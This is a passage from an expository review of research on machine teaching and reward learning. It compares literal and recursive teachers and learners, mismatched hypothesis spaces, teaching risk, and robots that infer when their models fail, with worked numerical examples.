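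In that comparison, both parties change at once. If only the learner becomes literal, she may do worse still. In the appendix example with h1 true, the recursive teacher ends up showing d1 and d2 equally often, which is what a literal learner expects under h2. She therefore becomes certain of h2, the false hypothesis, every time, while the recursive learner with the wrong prior is right half the time. So a learner who knows that her teacher is recursive has reason to stay recursive in this example, even if the teacher has misjudged her.

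Differences in the table have similar but milder effects. When Wang and colleagues altered one column of the learner's table, the success rate changed smoothly, slowly in some directions and quickly in others. They also simulated a teacher walking across a grid towards one of two goals while the learner misjudged how heavily the teacher discounted distant rewards. Both kinds of pair coped with this error, though the paper describes the recursive pair as "relatively less stable".

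In all these simulations the two tables have the same rows and columns and only positive entries, so neither party can lack a hypothesis that the other has. But the ceiling still applies when the columns differ. Suppose the teacher overlooks hypotheses to which the learner gives a total probability of m, and otherwise judges her prior correctly. He then overestimates her belief in the truth by a factor of 1/(1 − m), and her average belief in it cannot exceed 1 − m. If she starts with three equally likely hypotheses and he has thought of only two, the ceiling is 2/3. More lessons cannot raise it, because he never checks what she has learned.

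### A teacher who does not know the learner's hypotheses

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues study a teacher who can check what the learner has learned. The learner is literal, meaning that she adopts some hypothesis that fits all the labelled examples so far and doesn't consider why the teacher chose them. Their results therefore concern how many fewer examples a teacher needs when he chooses them well, and whether he can still achieve that reduction without knowing her hypothesis space.

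The first theorem is easiest to follow with an example that has three possible spaces. In this example, an engine has three gauges, and there are six sets of readings that a teacher could show.

| Example | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Gauge 3 | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | sound |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 | sound |
| c | 2 | 3 | 1 | sound |
| d | −1 | −2 | −3 | faulty |
| e | −2 | −1 | −3 | faulty |
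| f | −2 | −3 | −1 | faulty |

The learner watches only one gauge and looks for a cut-off above which the engine is sound. A cut-off at zero works on any gauge, so her hypothesis space contains a correct rule whichever gauge she watches. If the teacher knows that she watches gauge 1, he needs to show her only examples a and d. They restrict the cut-off to between −1 and 1, and any cut-off in that range classifies all six examples correctly. For gauge 2 he needs b and e, and for gauge 3 he needs c and f.

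A teacher who doesn't know which gauge the learner watches must show all six examples. If he leaves out engine a, a learner who watches gauge 1 sees no sound engine with a reading below 2, so she may put the cut-off at 1.5 and call a faulty. Each of the other five examples is also needed for one of the gauges. Dasgupta and colleagues prove the same for any number of gauges k. Two examples are enough if the teacher knows the learner's hypothesis space, but a teacher who doesn't know it and can't interact with the learner must label all 2k.

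The teacher can also be forced to label every item when all possible learners perceive the items in the same way. In a second construction, no item has a certain property, but each learner suspects that there may be a single exception within some group of items, and different learners suspect different groups. The teacher has to rule out every exception that any possible learner might suspect, so he must label everything.

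These theorems are compatible with the continuity of Sinkhorn scaling because the two kinds of result vary different things. A learner who watches gauge 2 has different cut-off rules from one who watches gauge 1, and the two spaces may share little besides the correct classification. Changing gauges therefore replaces columns, whereas the continuity theorem covers changes to the numbers inside them. Dasgupta and colleagues also measure success differently, by counting the examples needed to guarantee the right answer in the worst case, while the stability results measure how strongly the learner believes that answer.

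### Quizzing the learner

The teacher can recover most of what he has lost if he is allowed to ask questions. In the interactive version, the learner hands over her current rule after each batch of examples, and the teacher may test it on any item but cannot look inside it. He knows that her hypothesis space contains the truth and knows an upper limit on how many hypotheses it contains, but nothing else about it.

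The teacher keeps a weight for every item. With m items, each weight starts at 1/m, and each item has a threshold that he draws at random beforehand. He tests the learner's rule on all the items and stops if she gets none wrong. Otherwise, he doubles the weights of the items she got wrong until those weights sum to at least 1. Whenever an item's weight passes its threshold for the first time, he shows her that item with its correct label, so an item she keeps getting wrong soon becomes an example. She then gives him a new rule, and he repeats the process.

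The method needs few rounds because every wrong rule must misclassify at least one item in the smallest teaching set, even though the teacher doesn't know what that set is. Each doubling therefore doubles the weight of one of its items. No weight can exceed 2, so if the smallest teaching set has t items, there can be at most t log₂(2m) doublings. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to show that the expected number of examples is at most

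(1 + t log₂(2m)) × ln(N/δ)

where N is the limit on the number of hypotheses and δ is the allowed probability that the method fails to finish within t log₂(2m) rounds.

With 1,000 gauges there are 2,000 items, and a teacher who can't ask questions must label them all. A cut-off on one gauge can divide 2,000 items in at most 2,001 ways, so N = 2,001 is safe. With t = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 247 examples. The three-gauge engine has only six items, and the formula gives more than six examples, so it guarantees no saving over labelling everything. It starts to guarantee a saving at about 60 gauges.

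This requires the teacher to ask many questions. With 1,000 gauges, he may need 24 rounds of 2,000 questions, or about 48,000 in all. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that this suits machines better than people. They also prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the hypothesis space must ask about or label every item, since the learner might be wrong about any one of them.

Teaching takes less work if the learner can say when she is unsure. In another version, the teacher goes through the items once in random order. The learner answers "don't know" when the hypotheses she still considers possible disagree about an item, and the teacher gives her the label only for those items. For 1,000 gauges, the proven bound is about 233 examples and 2,000 questions. A computer can check for such disagreement fairly easily, but the paper calls this less reasonable to expect of a person.

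The first method was tested as a way to shrink training sets. From 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it selected 4,445 that trained a standard classifier to within one percentage point of its accuracy with the full set. The teacher didn't use the classifier's inner workings, so the method can greatly reduce the number of examples needed outside the worst cases that the theorems describe.

### Partial knowledge of the learner

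A teacher may know how the learner learns but not how she represents what she sees. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018) study a teacher and learner who describe each item by different lists of numbers. A rule unknown to the teacher translates his list into hers, and she learns by adjusting the weights she gives to her own numbers. He periodically asks for her predictions and works out which weights on his numbers would produce them. He then teaches an imaginary learner with those weights, whom he can observe completely.

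If the teacher describes each item with two numbers and the learner reports her predictions exactly, he can find her weights with two questions. For example, if she predicts 3 for an item he describes as (1, 0) and −1 for one he describes as (0, 1), her weights in his terms are 3 and −1. If she answers only yes or no, he can recover her weights only approximately. Liu and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a teacher who questions the learner this way brings her to the target faster than one who picks examples at random. They allow the learner's features to differ from the teacher's, but assume that she can tell apart any two items that he can.

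Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, consider a teacher who can't ask questions but has a rough idea of the learner. The learner keeps a score for each hypothesis, starting from her prior, and multiplies it by 1 − η, where η is her learning rate, whenever an example contradicts that hypothesis. The teacher picks the smallest set of examples that he expects to bring her error down to a target ε.

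If the teacher knows everything except the learner's prior, her error is still bounded. Suppose his estimate of her prior probability for each hypothesis is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high. If the target error is ε, her error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁). With a target of 5 per cent and estimates within 20 per cent either way, it is at most 7.5 per cent. But here too, the theorem gives no guarantee if he assigns zero probability to a hypothesis that she takes seriously, because δ₁ is then 1 and the denominator is zero.

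A mistake about the learning rate, η, can be much worse. If the teacher thinks η is 0.9, he expects two counterexamples to reduce a false hypothesis to a hundredth of its score. If η is really 0.5, they reduce it only to a quarter. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any such error there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. In practice, they found that the main cause was the teacher stopping too soon, and they suggest that he check the learner's actual progress before he stops.

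Nearly all these results assume that the learner's hypothesis space contains the truth. If it doesn't, Devidze and colleagues suggest that the teacher could aim for whichever of the learner's hypotheses makes the fewest errors, but he would need to know what her hypotheses are. If he used the quizzing method, he would find out that something was missing, because she would eventually have no rule left that fitted all his examples. A recursive teacher who relies on his own simulation of her would not find this out.

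## Which assumption is safer when a robot does not know whether it is being taught

The proofs about misjudged priors and unknown hypothesis spaces assume that someone is teaching. A robot watching a person often can't be sure of this, since people sometimes demonstrate a task and sometimes just do it. Milli and Dragan ask whether it does more harm to mistake someone who is just doing the task for a teacher, or to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task.

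In the grass example, when a human keeps to the pavement, the literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits, and the recursive robot becomes certain of it. If she is teaching, the literal robot's best guess is still always right. If she is just walking, she takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is fine, so the grass is fine on one in three of her pavement walks. Both robots guess wrong on those walks, but the recursive robot is certain of its guess, while the literal robot still sees a one-in-three chance that the grass is fine and so has a reason to ask or look for more evidence.

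### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. They consider any game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, such as the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Let U(H, R) be the payoff the pair can expect when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. H0 is the literal human, and the literal robot, R0, is the best response to her. H1 is the recursive human, who adapts her behaviour to R0, and the recursive robot, R1, is the best response to H1. Then

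U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with her.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 adapts to R0 and does at least as well with it as H0 did.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best response to H0.

The theorem requires the robot to respond as well as possible to the human it assumes, but the human only has to do no worse with the literal robot than she would by ignoring it. The proof therefore holds even if she teaches imperfectly. It also holds at deeper levels of reasoning, provided that the "recursive" pair is one level above the "literal" pair.

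We can quantify the ranking using the machine with three blocks. Suppose h1 (only A works) and h2 (A and B both work) are equally likely, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the truth, so payoffs nearer zero are better.

| Teacher | Learner | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | Recursive | −0.313 |
| Recursive | Literal | −0.340 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.477 |
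| Literal | Recursive | −0.514 |

The choice of score matters because the proof requires each learner to give the best response to the teacher she assumes. Reporting her posterior honestly is the best response under the logarithmic score but not under the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. Honest learners therefore don't meet the theorem's condition under the linear score, and step 3 of the proof fails. With a literal teacher, the recursive learner averages 0.700 on the linear score and the literal learner 0.667.

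The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, but not which robot will do better on average. That depends on how often people teach and on the sizes of the gaps in the ranking, which the theorem doesn't specify. In the block example, a recursive learner gains 0.027 over a literal one if the person is teaching recursively and loses 0.037 if the person is literal. The recursive learner therefore does better on average only if the chance that the person is teaching is above about 57 per cent.

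### What happened with real demonstrations

To test whether the ranking holds for people, Milli and Dragan reused demonstrations from an experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people recruited online steered a marker across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points a step, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. One group just played for points. The other group also knew that a partner would watch their route and use what they learned from it on a different grid, and that the partner's points would be added to their own as a bonus. Excluding two people with missing data left 29 in each group.

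People in the teaching group took less direct routes. They visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and sometimes looped over the same safe tiles. Ho and colleagues found that a standard literal algorithm learned the rewards better from these routes than from ordinary ones, as expected from step 2 of the proof.

Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal and a recursive robot. Both started with equal probabilities on the eight reward functions, updated them after every move, and named the most probable one at the end. The recursive robot assumed that the human was balancing earning points against raising the literal robot's belief in the true rewards. Milli and Dragan gave this model of the human the settings that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, had found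 to match people's behaviour most closely.

As the theorem predicts, a recursive robot watching people who were just playing was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were teaching. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the recursive one, though not significantly. The recursive robot's expected advantage therefore did not appear with human teachers, but it did when Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly.

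One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching all the time. The literal model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just playing, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group. Milli and Dragan therefore simulated a population in which 70.0 per cent taught and the rest acted literally. The recursive robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

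In another simulation, people switched between teaching and acting from one move to the next. The best-fitting rate for the group as a whole was half teaching and half acting, and at that rate the recursive robot was still 97 per cent accurate. With a separate rate for each person, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. The individual rates tended to cluster around two values, which suggests that people differed in how they understood the task or in how they chose to teach.

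This accounts for only part of the result. In the simulations, the recursive robot lost ten percentage points but was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that neither mixture captures. Milli and Dragan consider these unidentified departures the best reason to prefer a literal robot. They suggest making robots that people find easier to teach, and think simpler robots may have an advantage here.

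### Why a better model of behaviour can make worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the recursive robot by giving it a more realistic model of the human, the half-and-half mixture. The mixture predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either pure model, but the robot did no better. They explain how this can happen with a small example that has two possible rewards, θ1 and θ2, and three possible demonstrations. The robot has nine recorded demonstrations and two candidate models of the human, which differ only in what they predict under θ2.

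| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times recorded under θ1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times recorded under θ2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability under θ1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability under θ2, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability under θ2, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable as model 2 does. But knowing how common x3 is doesn't help a robot infer the reward, because x3 reveals θ2 under either model. Only x2 is ambiguous. Starting from even odds, a robot with model 1 still gives each reward a probability of 1/2 after seeing x2. Over the three recorded cases of x2, the probabilities it gives the true rewards multiply to (1/2)³ = 1/8. A robot with model 2 gives θ1 a probability of 1/3 and θ2 a probability of 2/3, so its product is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, which is larger than 1/8. Some copies of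 the paper print the exponent on 2/3 as 3, but x2 occurs only twice under θ2.

In this example, the prior causes the problem. The robot gives θ2 a prior probability of 1/2, although θ2 accounts for six of the nine demonstrations. Model 2 happens to compensate for this by overestimating how often θ2 leads to x2. With a prior of 2/3 on θ2, model 1 would score 4/27 and model 2 only 16/125, so the better predictor would also make the better inferences. A more accurate model of the human can therefore lead a robot with a wrong prior to worse inferences.

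Incorrect prior odds can't explain the error in the gridworld, where even odds were correct because each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions. But a model can improve its predictions by capturing habits that reveal little about the reward. For instance, it might correctly predict whether people loop over a safe tile three times or five, but still misjudge what it means when they avoid a colour.

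### When the ranking covers a mistaken teacher

The theorem covers only level mismatch. It assumes that the human and the robot consider the same rewards possible and share the same prior, and that the robot can be wrong only about whether the human is teaching. If the robot does not consider the true reward possible, or weighs the rewards wrongly, its posterior may no longer lead to the best response, and steps 1 and 3 can fail. If the human is wrong about what the robot considers possible, her teaching may be worse than no teaching, and step 2 can fail.

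The theorem covers some teachers who have the wrong alternatives in mind, such as the teacher of h2 who has never thought of h1 and so picks between A and B as a literal teacher would. Only one block works under each of h1 and h3, so if every teacher of h2 overlooks h1, teachers choose as literal teachers would under all three hypotheses. Step 3 then applies even if they are sincerely trying to teach, because the proof depends only on their choices.

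The theorem does not cover some other mistakes a teacher can make. Suppose a teacher of h2 thinks the learner is considering the possibility that only B works, when she is actually considering the possibility that only A works. The same calculation that previously led him to favour B now leads him to show A three times out of four. With h1 and h2 equally likely, the literal learner's average log score is −0.615 and the recursive learner's is −0.715. Both are worse than any score in the ranking, so the learner would have done better if the teacher had picked at random. The gap between the two learners also grows from 0.037 to 0.100.

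In this example, the recursive learner does better than the literal one only if teachers of h2 show A less than about 36 per cent of the time. A teacher who knows the learner's alternatives shows A 25 per cent of the time, one who overlooks h1 shows it 50 per cent, and one who guards against the wrong belief shows it 75 per cent. So a recursive learner can tolerate some error in what her teacher believes about her, but she loses her advantage well before his choices become random.

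### The case for a recursive robot

If people do teach, a robot that ignores this can fail to learn what they want. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* demonstrates this in a simulated kitchen, where a human and a robot cook together and only the human knows the recipe. In one scenario, she wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. The recursive robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it helps her make soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out what she wants.

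With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the recursive pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time and the literal pair 46 per cent. The literal pair reached only 71 per cent even when the human planned perfectly. The humans were simulated and behaved as the robot assumed, so the recursive robot was paired with a recursive human. The results show how much a pair can gain if both reason recursively, but not what happens if only the robot does.

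According to the same paper, the human and the robot must also share a convention for what each signal means. If a human can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, matching the colours is natural, but the opposite arrangement is just as stable once both expect it. The paper suggests that people usually settle on the most salient convention, and that robots will need to do the same.

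Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to the argument for literal robots. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. To build the first shape, the human must put the next block at the side.

To build the other shape, T, the pair needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places a block, and the robot then adds the last one.

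Suppose the human wants S and puts her block at the side. If the literal robot initially gave S a probability of b, her move raises that to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes her to be. For any b below 1/3, the result is less than 1/2, so the robot finishes T, and the human can then do nothing to stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term. A recursive robot reasons that someone who wanted T would have put her block on top, since only T fits that move. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for S, and the human can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first.

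Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. But a person who isn't thinking about the robot may find it too responsive. Suppose one person in four wants S. The literal robot always builds T, so it is right 75 per cent of the time with either kind of human. The recursive robot is always right with people who teach, but only 62.5 per cent of the time with literal humans, who put the block at the side half the time when they want T.

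These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, yet the recursive robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. In the machine example, the threshold was 57 per cent. The average also doesn't show that the literal robot never gives people who want S what they want.

Trained systems can depart from the ranking. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) paired artificial teachers with artificial learners and scored each pair by multiplying the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its accuracy at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a literal pair scored 0.15 and a recursive pair 0.62. A recursive learner with a literal teacher scored 0.52, although the ranking would put that pair last. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the literal learner makes the best possible use of a literal teacher's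 demonstrations. A system trained on few examples may fall well short of that.

People who interpret demonstrations also seem to cope better than the theorem's recursive robot. Ho and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 gridworld routes to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to show which colours were safe. Routes from the teaching group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. Being told about the teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14, an effect that was only just significant. This information did not help significantly less when it was false, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule this out. Perhaps the participants who were told about the teaching paid closer attention.

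Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, report a similar pattern when literal and recursive models interpreted the same routes. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result, but the two papers scored the models differently. Ho, Cushman and colleagues averaged the probability a model gave the correct answer for each colour, a linear score that favours confidence. Milli and Dragan counted how often the robot's best guess was right about all three colours.

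The 2020 paper also tested a model that did not assume in advance whether the demonstrator meant to inform anyone. Under this model, the teaching group's routes gave more evidence of that intention, so a robot may be able to learn from behaviour whether it is being taught.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, apply a similar idea to language and test it with people. Their speaker knows which features make a mushroom valuable and advises a listener who is about to pick some. She can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). If the listener will make only one choice without her, she should steer them to the best mushroom in view, but if they will make many, she should describe whichever feature matters most in general, even if it doesn't affect the present choice.

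A recursive listener who misjudges how many choices the speaker has in mind will misread her. If she mentions blue because there is a bad blue mushroom in front of them, a listener who thinks she is planning for the long run will conclude that blue matters more than it does. Sumers and colleagues cite the danger of a wrong model of the speaker, and reduce it by having the listener infer both the number of choices and the rewards. They report that this listener recovered people's reward functions in an online experiment.

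*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) likewise models people as teaching when they explain a preference, and treats the features they mention as a sign of which ones matter. That inference is risky if someone leaves out a feature because she forgot it or assumed it was obvious. The listener model from Sumers and colleagues can allow for uncertainty about the speaker's purpose, but it still assumes that speaker and listener describe mushrooms by the same six features and understand the words for them the same way.

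## Simulated reward learners that lack the demonstrator's features or concepts

Sumers and colleagues could give their speaker and listener the same six features because they had designed the mushrooms. A person who shows a household robot how to carry a cup of coffee may care about something for which the robot has no feature, such as how close the cup comes to her clothes. The robot then looks for the best explanation of her demonstration among reward functions that are all wrong. Most of the evidence on how this space mismatch impairs a machine's learning comes from simulations published between 2018 and 2023, along with a few small experiments with people.

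### What the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study an expert who demonstrates a task to a learner that perceives only part of what matters. The expert describes each situation s by a vector of features φ(s). The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w* · φ(s), where the weight vector w* has norm 1. The learner receives Aφ(s) instead, where the matrix A represents its "worldview". In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features.

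For any policy π (a rule for choosing actions), let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature under that policy, with later steps counting for less. The true value of the policy is then w* · μ(π). The learner is literal and imitates the expert by finding a policy whose totals match hers on the features it can observe, as several standard algorithms do.

Two policies look the same to this learner if their totals differ only by some v for which Av = 0. The *teaching risk*, ρ, measures how much such an invisible difference can matter:

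ρ = the largest value of w* · v, over all v of length at most 1 with Av = 0

It runs from 0, when the learner can see everything the reward depends on, to 1, when it can see none of it. If A just deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner matches the expert's totals to within ε in its own view, the true values of their policies differ by less than

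ε/σ + ρD

Here D is the greatest distance between the totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales the differences that the learner can see. More careful imitation reduces only the first term, so the second remains even if the learner copies the expert perfectly.

The paper illustrates the problem with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at each step. Its best policy is to move right to cell 5 and then alternate between cells 4 and 5, which earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, where the reward is 0, so ρ = 1.

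If the expert demonstrates the best policy, the learner sees an agent that passes through the middle cell at most once. Going to the left-hand end and alternating between cells 1 and 2 would look the same to the learner, but it earns −0.75 a step. The expert can limit the loss by demonstrating a worse policy, alternating between cells 3 and 4 for 0.25 a step. The learner may then alternate between cells 2 and 3 and earn −0.25 a step, which looks optimal to a learner that supposes the middle cell is valuable, since no other policy visits that cell more often.

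The safer demonstration protects the learner against the worst outcome but does not raise its average reward. If the learner is equally likely to adopt either of the two policies it cannot tell apart, its expected reward is zero whichever pair the expert leads it to. The expert can choose the safer demonstration only because she knows what the learner cannot see.

Haug and colleagues also show that, under a technical assumption about the set of possible totals, the truly best policy is suboptimal for every reward function the learner can express whenever ρ is above zero. In the row of cells, an agent rewarded for being in the middle cell would keep returning to it, and one penalised for being there would never cross it. The best policy does neither, so the expert's perfect behaviour appears suboptimal to this learner.

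### Supplying the missing features

Haug and colleagues therefore let the expert teach features as well as demonstrate. This might mean installing another sensor on a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. In each round, the expert adds whichever available feature lowers ρ the most, and the learner retrains on the expert's demonstrations. In the row of cells, a sensor for cell 5 would lower ρ from 1 to 0.77, and another for cell 1 would lower it to 0.45. The method restricts the expert to a fixed list of features because she would otherwise just add the reward as a feature.

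The researchers tested this on simulated grids of 400 cells, divided into 100 blocks with one feature each and random rewards. They first gave learners random worldviews. Performance varied less as ρ fell, but many learners did well even when ρ was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic. Learners did best when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because they then only needed to find one good place eventually.

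In the main comparison, the expert had 70 features to choose from, and the results were averages over 100 random grids. Choosing features by teaching risk worked significantly better than choosing them at random. It worked almost as well as simulating the learner's training with each remaining feature and choosing the best one, which takes far longer and requires the expert to know the learner's algorithm. To choose by teaching risk, she needs to know only the true reward and what the learner cannot see. Knowing what the learner cannot see may still be hard, since teachers in the study by Aboody and colleagues misjudged what learners had in mind.

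A year later, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, measured how much worse learners do when a teacher ignores their limits. The learners could see all the relevant features, but some preferred to avoid certain markers on a grid, some of which were near the most valuable objects. One simulated teacher demonstrated the best route regardless of the learner's preferences, and another took them into account.

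| Learner | Reward with a teacher that ignores its limits | Reward with a teacher that allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| No markers to avoid | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids markers near the best objects | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Avoids the widest range of markers | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The first teacher kept leading the constrained learners towards objects they would not approach, so the learners never learned about the slightly less valuable objects within their reach. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that without feedback, a teacher that does not know the learner's constraints can generally do no better than this. A teacher that could observe what the learner did after each lesson came close to the results of a fully informed teacher within a few rounds.

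### A demonstrator with a simpler picture of the world

The hypothesis spaces can also differ because the demonstrator has noticed less than the observer. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, use the term *construal* for the simplified picture of the world that a person uses to plan. In their example, someone stands in a bicycle lane because she has not noticed it. An observer who assumes that she sees the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

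Standard inverse planning asks how likely the person's path would be under each reward function R if she planned with the true rules of the world. Rane and colleagues replace the true rules with a construal C, which may differ from them, and infer both unknowns together:

P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

One experiment used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blue blocks. The blocks are solid, except that some have a light blue notch that people can walk through. A simulated demonstrator either knows about the notches or treats every block as solid, and prefers either the pink or the yellow goal, which makes four kinds of demonstrator. Each kind walks through three mazes.

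The difficult case is the demonstrator who prefers the pink goal but does not know about notches. In one maze, she reaches the pink goal by an ordinary route. In the other two, she could reach it only through a notch, so she settles for yellow. An observer who assumes that she knows about notches sees her choose yellow twice and pink once.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows what each kind of inference makes of this. Suppose a demonstrator who thinks both goals are within reach picks her favourite nine times out of ten, and one who thinks only yellow is within reach always picks yellow. All four kinds of demonstrator are equally likely at the start. Her three choices then have these probabilities:

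| | Knows about notches | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who infers only the reward uses the left-hand column and gives a 90 per cent probability that she prefers yellow. An observer who also infers the construal uses the whole table and gives an 83 per cent probability that she prefers pink. The second observer's conclusion depends on the maze with the ordinary route. If the observers saw only the other two mazes, the first would be 99 per cent sure of yellow. The second would lean towards yellow at 64 per cent, because someone who thinks she has no choice reveals nothing about her preference.

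Simulations by Rane and colleagues gave the same result. In the difficult case, the reward-only model assigned high probability to yellow having the higher reward, while the joint model correctly favoured pink. When the demonstrator knew about notches, the two models did equally well.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the construal. If γ is the discount factor, R_max the largest reward in absolute terms, and Δ the greatest difference between the true and imagined outcomes of any action, then the loss is at most

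γ × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

This limit is uninformative for Rane and colleagues' own mazes unless γ is low, although they call it tight. Walking into a notch and bumping into a wall have no outcome in common, so Δ takes its maximum value of 2. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 180. But every policy's value then lies between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger than the formula is.

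The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about notches. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 per cent identified the preferred goal, and in the difficult case 70 per cent did, which is well above chance. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the reward-only model's, though four data points are very few for a correlation.

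The instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and that some goals could therefore seem out of reach. Participants therefore started with the hypothesis that the reward-only model lacked. The result shows that people can use such a hypothesis once they have it, although three in ten still gave the wrong answer. It doesn't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. The joint model has the same advantage, because its designers wrote both construals into it. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings, where a person might be overlooking almost anything.

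### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot that cannot list everything a person might care about could still detect when its list has failed. Inverse planning already has a possible warning sign, a low value of β, which measures how reliably a person picks good actions. β came out low for the woman who turned round in the street. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β along with the person's objective, whereas earlier methods fixed β in advance. They call the inferred β the robot's *situational confidence*.

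If one of the robot's objectives explains the behaviour well, that objective gets a high probability together with a high β. If none does, the best explanation under every objective is that the person acted almost at random. Random behaviour is equally likely whatever she wants, so the robot's beliefs about her objective stay close to its prior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could then stop and ask her what she means, while one doing a task nearby could ignore the correction and continue. They also suggest planning with the combined beliefs about β and the objective, so that input the robot cannot explain has little effect.

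In a test of the idea, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every objective.

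The method also failed on some demonstrations from another starting position, because routes that kept the cup away from the person happened to keep it away from the laptop too. Given one of these routes, the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other people ignored the laptop when choosing their routes, and combining all twelve demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence.

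The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but according to the robot's formula they should have moved it straight down first. The robot therefore seemed to explain single demonstrations poorly, even though it had the right feature. With all twelve demonstrations, it found the correct objective.

For corrections, where someone pushes the robot while it is moving, Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate. Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. With k dimensions of movement and a weight λ on effort, the estimate is

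β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose height is the only feature the robot's model includes. If a person pushes the robot down by 1 unit and sideways by 0.3, the wasted effort in the bracket is 1.09 − 1 = 0.09. If she pushes it down by 1 and sideways by 3, the wasted effort is 10 − 1 = 9, and the robot's confidence is a hundred times lower. It infers that she probably wasn't trying to change its height, so it barely updates its estimate of what she wants.

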